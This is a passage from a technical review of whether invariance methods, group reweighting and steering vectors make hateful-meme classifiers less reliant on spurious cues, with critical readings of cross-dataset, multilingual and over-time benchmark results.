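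A more automatic method, SpRAy, makes a heatmap of the image regions that influenced each prediction and groups similar heatmaps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it to find the groups that methods such as group DRO need. It worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. On photographs of faces, where the cue was a watermark's opacity, SpRAy put 30 images into one rare group, but only six belonged there. In another test, where the intended cue was gender, it often grouped the photographs by background color instead. Meme templates are visually distinctive, which should help, but memes also have many other recurring features, such as fonts and borders, that could mislead the grouping in the same way.

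### What comparison studies found, and how they chose their settings

IRM's results depend heavily on λ, which an operator can't tune on unlabeled posts from a new community. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings in the original digit experiment partly by accuracy on the reversed test, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. Adragna and colleagues used the reversed test to choose settings for both methods.

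Early benchmarks with more careful tuning gave discouraging results for invariance methods. DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods on image classification and reported results separately for hyperparameters chosen with and without data from the test source. According to Dranker and colleagues, well-tuned ERM outperformed the alternatives. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, includes Civil Comments, and Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM there either. Both benchmarks predate today's vision-language models, but applying invariance methods to those models involves the same problem of choosing λ.

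#### Language inference

In 2021, Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using increasingly realistic cues. In a toy version with artificial sentences, ERM got 0% on the reversed test and IRM got 100%. They then added a marker to real sentence pairs that indicated the correct answer 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Finally, they used two natural cues in the datasets: wording in the second sentence that gives away the answer, and words that the two sentences share. The realistic tests used BERT as the classifier. The last row of the table shows macro-F1, and the other rows show accuracy.

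| Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Added marker, always misleading | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Natural wording cue, misleading | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Natural wording cue, helpful | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| No clear wording cue | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Shared words, misleading | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The gains on misleading examples are small, and on the natural cues they are about the size of the variation between training runs. A model trained without the added marker reached 88.9% on the first test, so IRM removed less than half of the damage from the marker. On two benchmarks for the natural cues, IRM did no better than ERM, and on one of them it did worse. The paper's main text doesn't say how the researchers chose λ, though it describes the tuning as an open problem. Some IRM runs on smaller training sets collapsed to near-chance performance.

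IRM also did worse when fewer training examples contained the cue, which matters for memes because any single template is rare. This happens because the IRMv1 penalty shrinks faster than the classifier's gain from using the cue. If a template appears in 1% of memes rather than all of them, the gain shrinks to a hundredth, but the penalty shrinks to a ten-thousandth because it squares a derivative that also shrinks to a hundredth. In the example with 80% and 90% agreement, the λ needed to discourage the template therefore rises from roughly 20 to roughly 2,000. With limited data, such a large λ risks discouraging the good features too.

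#### Text shortcuts with different causes

Grunenwald and colleagues got much better results in November 2026. They trained a linear classifier on vectors from a small language model, DistilBERT, which they left unchanged. They used two environments and a reversed test. In one set of experiments, they inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" throughout each text to match its label. In another, they selected texts so that an existing feature, such as length, predicted the label. The table gives accuracy on the reversed tests.

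| Cue | Task | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Helpful or unhelpful book reviews | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Inserted words | News topics | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Inserted words | Film genres | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Selected texts | Helpful or unhelpful book reviews | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selected texts | News topics | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selected texts | Film genres | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM lost 2 to 8 points on in-domain versions of these six tests. A third kind of cue came from a hidden factor that influenced both the label and the inserted word. For this cue, IRM is 7 to 46 points ahead of ERM in the main results, but ERM is ahead in every comparison in the paper's table of λ settings, so these results are unreliable.

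Favorable conditions explain much of the success. Only one main cue varied in each experiment, and a theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that two environments are enough for one cue. The researchers kept the classes balanced, which rules out the prevalence problem. In the tests with inserted words, they also mislabeled 20% of the training texts in each environment so that the shortcut would predict the training labels better than the real content did. With clean labels, ERM reached 80.7% on the news task, while IRM reached 73.3% at the standard λ of 100. The researchers had chosen this λ because it did well on the reversed tests.

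Two further experiments used more natural cues. In one, a classifier identified which of two professions a short biography described, and the cue was the person's gender. Gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, IRM with λ set to 1,000 raised accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, because gender is more useful to a classifier when the real evidence is weak. By the same reasoning, a meme classifier that is poor at recognizing irony would depend more on a group's name or a template.

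The other experiment more closely resembles the case of a template that carries some meaning of its own. The researchers replaced actors' names in film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With a λ of 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading actor rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty also overcorrected, making positive reviews easier to recognize when they contained Adam Sandler's name, although the training data had linked him to negative ones. With a λ of 10, overall accuracy was slightly better than ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%), but the classifier remained sensitive to the names. When the actors appeared in more reviews, the best λ changed again.

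#### Images with very few counterexamples

In their April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and four other corrections, but not IRM, when examples that break the spurious link are scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 for choosing settings. In the more extreme version of each, 98% of the images in each class had the cue typical of that class, which left each rare group with eight training images and two for choosing settings.

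Group DRO raised average group accuracy on all nine dataset versions, by 0.3 to 17.3 points. The best method overall, CFKD, came first on six of the nine. It edits training images until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the prediction should have changed, and CFKD adds the edited images that misled the classifier to the training data with their correct labels. Researchers have proposed similar counterfactual training data for memes. But the "expert" in the experiment was a network trained on balanced data, which an operator wouldn't have. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

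Delzer and Bender chose settings mostly by average group accuracy on validation data as skewed as the training data. This avoids tuning on test data, but two images per group are too few to compare settings reliably. A classifier that guesses gets both images in a group right one time in four, so a search over 20 independent settings would almost certainly include one that does so by chance. On watermarked faces, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's faulty ones. Better labels can't explain that difference, so it probably reflects which model happened to score well on the validation images.

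A compromise for memes would be to train on several platforms and choose λ by performance on another labeled platform. This doesn't use data from the final test community, but it requires at least three sources, and the chosen λ may not suit a community with different cues.

### What could serve as environments for memes

Kamath and colleagues point out that invariance is defined by comparing only feature values that occur in more than one environment. A split can't test a cue that appears in just one, so the four most obvious ways of dividing a meme collection each miss different cues.

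| Environments | Cues they could expose | Cues they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Templates and jokes that communities use differently | Cues with the same link on every platform |
| Periods | Cues tied to news events or passing fashions | Cues that stay stable until after training |
| Target groups | Words and images that accompany hate against some groups but not others | The groups' own names |
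| Templates | Caption phrases that are hateful with some pictures and harmless with others | The templates themselves |

**Platforms** fit the original argument best, because the same templates circulate on many of them. But platforms also differ in how common hate is and in what their rules prohibit. Treating existing datasets as platforms makes this worse. MAMI labels a racist meme without misogyny as harmless, while Hateful Memes labels it as hateful, so IRM would treat good evidence of racism as unstable. The websites behind MAMI are no better, since the dataset includes only misogynous memes from some of them. The best classifier for such a site flags everything, so the site's data can't help separate good features from bad ones.

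**Time periods** are easier to record, and one team can label every period under the same rules. But IRM may discard a symbol because its meaning really has changed. If a cartoon was harmless in spring and a racist signal by autumn, its link to hate is unstable across periods, even though moderators in autumn need the classifier to use it.

Splitting the training data by **target group** would help find patterns of abuse that apply to more than one group. But nearly every meme in the immigrant environment refers to immigrants, and memes in the other environments rarely do, so IRM can't compare the group's name across environments and may leave the unfair association in place. This split could also penalize legitimate evidence such as "dishwasher", which is an insult when people use it about women but not about most other targets.

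**Templates** would offer by far the most environments. A caption such as "Love the way you smell today" would be hateful in the skunk environment and harmless in the roses one, so IRM would discourage a classifier from relying on the words alone. But each template is constant within its environment and absent from the others, so the split can't reveal overreliance on it. Most environments would also be too small to measure a feature's reliability precisely. Bates and colleagues' catalogue averages fewer than ten examples per template, and even with 50 memes, the measured reliability of a feature that is right 75% of the time would typically be off by about six percentage points.

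Splitting the training data by both platform and time period seems the most promising way to expose template cues. Four platforms and four quarters would give 16 environments. With 1,000 memes in each, annotators would have to label 16,000 memes under one set of rules, compared with 10,000 in the original Hateful Memes dataset. Environments from the same platform would probably resemble each other, so they would separate fewer combinations of cues than 16 unrelated communities would.

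## How classifiers perform on new meme styles, communities and periods

A classifier that has stopped relying on spurious cues should keep most of its accuracy on memes from a new source. Researchers usually check this by training on one dataset and testing on another. The main studies didn't include IRM or group DRO, so they mainly measure how much accuracy drops without those methods. Accuracy may also drop because hate is more common in one dataset, the annotators used different definitions, or the new memes are harder to classify.

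### Memes collected from Pinterest

Annotators rebuilt the memes in Hateful Memes on stock photographs, so an early question was whether classifiers trained on them would work on memes that people actually share. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest in the spring of 2021. They labeled a meme hateful if it came up in a search for "sexist memes" or a slur, and harmless if it came up in a search for "wholesome" or "food". By this rule, 37% were hateful. They also point out that the winning entry in the 2020 Hateful Memes competition exploited a simple statistical bias in how Facebook built the dataset, which would not help in classifying memes from Pinterest.

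Hateful Memes includes the typed text of each meme, but on a real platform, optical character recognition (OCR) software has to read it from the picture. Kirk and colleagues compared three OCR programs on 100 memes from each source. For Pinterest, the best combination of program and image settings produced text with a similarity of 0.67 to a hand-typed version, where 1 is a perfect match. The same program reached only 0.30 with image settings tuned to Hateful Memes.

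The Pinterest memes also came in more formats. About 15% were just text on a plain background and 7% were screenshots, for example of conversations, while Hateful Memes has almost none of either. A feature can also be a cue in one source but not in another. Faces were about equally common in hateful and harmless examples from Hateful Memes (73% and 72%), but on Pinterest they appeared in 52% of hateful memes and 39% of harmless ones.

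The table shows F1 for the hateful class on 540 memes from each source. Every classifier except untrained CLIP was trained on the Hateful Memes dataset.

| Classifier | Hateful Memes, typed text | Hateful Memes, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image only | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| Late fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Early fusion (MMBT-Grid) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
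| CLIP image features, no training on memes | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| CLIP image features, trained linear classifier | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

OCR errors can explain the text-only classifier's entire drop, since it did no worse on Pinterest than on Hateful Memes with OCR text. The late fusion model lost three points with OCR text and another nine on Pinterest, so OCR errors explain only part of its drop.

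Kirk and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalizes very well because it learned from about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, but these scores are weak evidence for that. When 37% of memes are hateful, flagging every meme gives an F1 of 0.54. On the Pinterest memes, CLIP without further training only matched that score, and the version with further training scored three points higher. The other classifiers may have scored lower just because they flagged too few memes, which a lower threshold would fix. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

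### Whether text or images carry over between datasets

Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, asked which half of a meme a classifier can still use on another dataset. They trained three image-text classifiers on each of HarMeme, MAMI and Hateful Memes, and tested each on all three. The macro-F1 scores for VisualBERT are typical:

| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
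|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MAMI | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Across the three classifiers, changing the dataset lowered scores by an average of 0.28. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on a balanced test such as MAMI's, so most of the transferred classifiers did no better than chance.

Aggarwal and colleagues then trained text classifiers on nine collections of hate speech, about 107,000 posts, none of them memes, and tested them on the memes' text alone. BERT averaged 0.51 over the three datasets. The image-text classifiers, each scored with the better of its two possible training sets, averaged 0.47 to 0.55. The researchers conclude that only the text lets a classifier generalize. A more cautious reading is that the classifiers barely transferred and the images helped little. All the averages are close to chance, so the scores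 may be similar only because both kinds of classifier failed.

For their second line of evidence, Aggarwal and colleagues hid random sets of words and image patches from the late fusion classifier and measured how much each one changed the output. Words accounted for 83% of the total effect. Adding an automatically written caption of the picture to the training text cut that share to 52%, but F1 also fell slightly, by 0.02 on average, so relying more on the picture didn't help the classifier. They also cite an earlier study of COVID-19 memes in which the image mattered twice as much as the text, though that study measured this differently.

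Finally, they chose 100 hateful memes that show well-known people and made benign confounders for them. They made the image confounders by manually replacing the person with a comparable figure, for example by exchanging Anne Frank and Adolf Hitler. They made the text confounders with Polyjuice, a program that makes controlled edits to sentences. The late fusion classifier trained on Hateful Memes had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the text confounders and 0.43 on the image confounders. The gap was similar after training on MAMI (0.39 and 0.17) but almost disappeared after training on HarMeme (0.45 and 0.42).

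The classifier evidently detected changed words more readily than changed faces. Recognizing that a different face reverses a joke's meaning requires historical knowledge, which ResNet, the classifier's image network, probably lacked. A modern VLM can often name the person, but that doesn't solve the transfer problem, since RA-HMD's logistic classifier and MemePIVOT, both built on newer models, also did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on.

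### The same meme aimed at ten groups

Datasets differ in so many ways that the cause of a drop in performance from one to another is seldom clear. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separately varies how a meme conveys its message (its "functionality") and which group it names.

Four researchers studied current memes for about a month and collected about 800 candidate designs. They kept the 500 that all four thought would work for any target. Each design became ten memes that differ only in the target group: Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. The pictures are stock photographs and popular meme templates. Hateful Memes lacks such templates.

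The 5,000 memes cover 25 functionalities. Some memes disguise the target, for example by writing "FFFFFF people" and "000000 people", the color codes for white and black. One meme announces a "good" member of a group and adds that B² is less than 4AC, which implies that no such person exists because a quadratic equation with that property has no real solutions. Others say that people must not be against a group, then add that it's "opposite day". Five functionalities are harmless by design, including counterspeech that criticizes people who hate a group.

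Because the ten versions of a meme share a label, a group's name can't help predict the label within FBHM. Two experts labeled the 500 base memes separately and agreed well (kappa = 0.84). Those labels may still be wrong for some versions, since a stereotype about one group may make no sense about another, but a researcher who later checked 200 test memes agreed with 94% of the labels.

The test set has 4,500 memes. After fine-tuning on Hateful Memes, Qwen-3, an eight-billion-parameter generative vision-language model, had a macro-F1 of 74.05 on that dataset but only 45.53 on FBHM. GPT-5-mini, without fine-tuning, scored 73.62 on Hateful Memes and 50.23 on FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues take these drops as proof that the models had learned spurious rules from particular datasets.

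### What the low scores on FBHM mean

Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so a classifier that labels every meme hateful would have an accuracy of 66.7% and a macro-F1 of 40. Tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 49. The last two columns of the table follow from each model's accuracy and macro-F1, together with the numbers of hateful and harmless memes.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes flagged (%) | Harmless memes flagged (%) |
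|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 66.7 | 40.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pixtral, not fine-tuned | 65.4 | 41.5 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen-3, not fine-tuned | 54.8 | 46.0 | 71 | 78 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 54.8 | 45.5 | 72 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6 | 52.4 | 65 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.4 | 50.2 | 74 | 73 |

Pixtral scored low because it labelled almost every meme "hateful". The other models also lean towards "hateful", but their main problem is that they fail to distinguish hateful memes from harmless ones. GPT-5-mini flagged both at the same rate, so its answers carried no information about the label. Qwen-3 flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones, which is worse than guessing.

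This can happen partly because Bhaskar and colleagues selected designs that current models mishandle. Many of the hateful memes look innocent, and many of the harmless ones contain hostile words. With 32 labeled examples in the prompt, Qwen-3 correctly classified only 25% of the memes in the harmless contrast group. The largest clusters of false alarms were counterspeech and harmless memes with distorted lettering. In both, the models seem to have based their predictions on a group's name, often next to a hostile word, rather than on the meme's message about the group. This is a plausible spurious cue, but confirming it would require removing the name or the hostile word and checking whether the prediction changes.

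The results do not support the claim that the models learned their faults from Hateful Memes or MAMI. Qwen-3 scored 46.0 on FBHM without any fine-tuning, so its poor performance there must come from pretraining or from the difficulty of the memes. Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes raised its score on that dataset by almost six points, but the gain did not transfer to FBHM, where it scored 45.5.

### Steering a model with 500 examples

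Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to repair the models with 500 FBHM memes that they kept out of the test. They used learnable steering vectors, which add a correction to the model's internal state at every layer:

h′ = h + c · α · v

Here h is the state of one layer, v is the vector learned for that layer, α is its learned strength, and c is an overall strength that the operator sets afterwards. For example, if a two-number state is (2, −1), v is (0.5, 1), α is 0.8 and c is 1.5, the new state is (2.6, 0.2). In their example, each of the 32 layers has 4,096 numbers, which makes about 131,000 values to learn, compared with 29.4 million for LoRA.

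Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first term pushes the steered model's answer toward the one the original model gives when its prompt includes 32 random examples. The second, with half the weight, is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label. Both apply only to the first token of the answer. When the researchers applied the loss to the whole answer, the macro-F1 of the untuned Qwen-3 fell from 72.8 to 66.6.

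The table gives macro-F1 on the FBHM test set.

| Model | No adaptation | 32 examples in the prompt | LoRA | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, not fine-tuned | 46.0 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 45.5 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on MAMI | 46.8 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 75.4 |
| Pixtral, not fine-tuned | 41.5 | 43.6 | 41.5 | 58.1 |
| InternVL-3.5, not fine-tuned | 46.8 | 48.6 | 45.0 | 52.5 |

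The best version of Qwen-3 learned to tell hateful memes from harmless ones, flagging 85% of the hateful memes and 35% of the harmless ones. The prompt examples alone barely helped, so most of the gain presumably came from the correct labels rather than from imitating the prompted model. InternVL-3.5 gained much less. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, mainly because it began flagging nearly everything, including 86% of the harmless memes.

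None of this shows that steering makes a model robust to unfamiliar styles. The 500 steering memes come from 50 designs, an average of two designs per functionality. None of these designs appear in the test set, but both sets cover the same functionalities and ten targets, with nearly the same balance of labels (70% hateful). Steering therefore exposed the model to every type of trick in the test.

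A meme's functionality may even reveal its label. In the manual check of 200 memes, every meme in the visual-format and visual-metaphor groups was hateful, while the contrast group is harmless by design. A model could therefore often answer correctly by recognizing the format without understanding the attack, much as a classifier can rely on a template. Accuracy on the visual metaphors rose from 53% to 92% for the Qwen-3 model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes. To measure invariance, researchers could train the vectors on 20 functionalities and test them on the other five.

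The comparison with LoRA is also doubtful. After LoRA training, the Qwen-3 model that had been strong on Hateful Memes scored 68.6 there, 79.6 on MAMI and 46.3 on FBHM, close to the untuned model's 68.3, 78.6 and 46.0. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the loss on Hateful Memes to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. But the scores would look the same if the new LoRA matrices had replaced the earlier fine-tuning and then learned almost nothing. Learning only that most FBHM memes are hateful would have raised accuracy to 66.7%, but it stayed at 54.5%.

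Steering left scores on Hateful Memes and MAMI mostly intact, but the researchers chose c separately for each dataset. For FBHM, they chose it on the same 500 memes they had used to train the vectors. An operator with a mixed stream of posts would need one setting that works for all of them, or a way to tell which setting each post needs. The operator would also need access to the model's internal states, which rules out commercial models available only through an API.

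### Memes in other languages

A new community usually brings a new language and new labeling rules. Wang and colleagues tested models on six existing datasets of memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They fine-tuned two specialized meme classifiers, PromptHate and Pro-Cap, on each language and tested them on the others. PromptHate transferred well only between closely related languages, such as from Spanish to Italian, and its scores fell sharply on distant ones. General VLMs without fine-tuning, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored higher on average and varied less between languages, though even Gemini's scores varied widely.

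Part of the specialist classifiers' sharp drop in performance may come from differences between the datasets. In the Arabic dataset, 13% of memes are hateful, compared with 50% in the Italian one, and the Spanish dataset has a third label for inappropriate content. A classifier can interpret a foreign meme correctly and still mislabel it under the new dataset's rules.

Running the captions through Google Translate, while leaving the pictures and any words printed on them unchanged, made detection worse. Prompting in the local language helped some models, but GPT-4o mini then raised more false alarms because it reacted to slang and aggressive words even in harmless or sarcastic memes. It did this less often with an English prompt. A model's reliance on a spurious cue can thus change with the prompt's language alone.

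### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

The most systematic study of change over time covers only text. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on English-language Reddit posts from Singapore, dated 2017 to 2022. Words can change meaning in that time. In Britain, for example, "gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult. The researchers report that most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the years and better at recognizing harmless ones, and suggest that the models rely on outdated associations.

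A change in the share of hateful posts would produce the same pattern. One model, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have labeled every post harmless, and its yearly scores imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to 29% in 2022. A drop like this lowers F1 for the hateful class even if a model detects hateful posts just as well. The error rates of the two models with the highest average scores can be calculated using these shares, assuming both models gave a valid answer to every post.

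| | GPT-4o, 2017 | GPT-4o, 2022 | FLAN-T5-xl, 2017 | FLAN-T5-xl, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| F1, harmless posts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hateful posts detected | 81% | 81% | 74% | 66% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 31% | 36% | 23% | 30% |

GPT-4o detected the same share of hateful posts in both years and flagged slightly more harmless ones, so most of its apparent decline in F1 comes from a change in the share of posts that were hateful. FLAN-T5-xl got worse on both measures, so changing language probably does matter for some models, but less than the F1 scores suggest.

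A second experiment tested new words. The researchers labeled 341 sentences and paired each with a version that replaced an ordinary word with one that had emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". The replacement kept the meaning, so the predicted label should not change. Six of the 20 models changed the label in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. Google's Perspective API, a dedicated toxicity classifier, changed it in only 3% and also had the highest macro-F1 (0.71). Larger models were not consistently more stable.

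Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on these tests with their rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and every 90% confidence interval included zero. Good benchmark results therefore don't reliably identify the models that perform best under change. But the Reddit posts, unlike the benchmarks, come from Singapore, so time may not be the only reason for the mismatch.

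No comparable study follows a fixed meme classifier over several years. The 2025 tests of RepMD and PATMD used recent memes, but each covered a few months and compared VLMs with and without retrieved knowledge. TSplit keeps test templates out of the training data, which simulates the arrival of new templates, but all its memes come from the same collections.

### Current general models

Research on memes lags behind model releases. *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) still tests GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the strongest commercial model in the FBHM study is GPT-5-mini, a smaller GPT-5 model. These models' failures don't show how a current flagship model would perform.

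The closest evidence comes from Sharma and Patil's test of GPT-5.5 and other large models on HarMeme without any training examples. GPT-5.5 matched 69.5% of the human labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. MemePIVOT did far better, but it had been trained on examples of what HarMeme's annotators counted as harmful, and the general models had no such guidance. The test is also weak evidence about new styles, because HarMeme's memes may have been in the large models' training data. A fairer test would give the large models the annotators' written rules and use memes posted after the models' training ended.

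### Deployment at Meta

Meta is already replacing part of its human moderation with general AI models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced in March that more advanced systems would take over work from outside moderation contractors, and that they could adapt quickly to regional code words and slang in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta said it would deploy a system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. It published results for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not for hate speech or memes. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), employees told *The Guardian* in November that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly remove posts. Meta replied that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on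 average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all languages and types of post can improve while results for Arabic or Bengali memes get worse. Neither the company's figures nor the employees' complaints can show whether spurious cues are responsible. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so if reviewers have habitually removed harmless posts with a certain template or group name, the models could learn to do the same.
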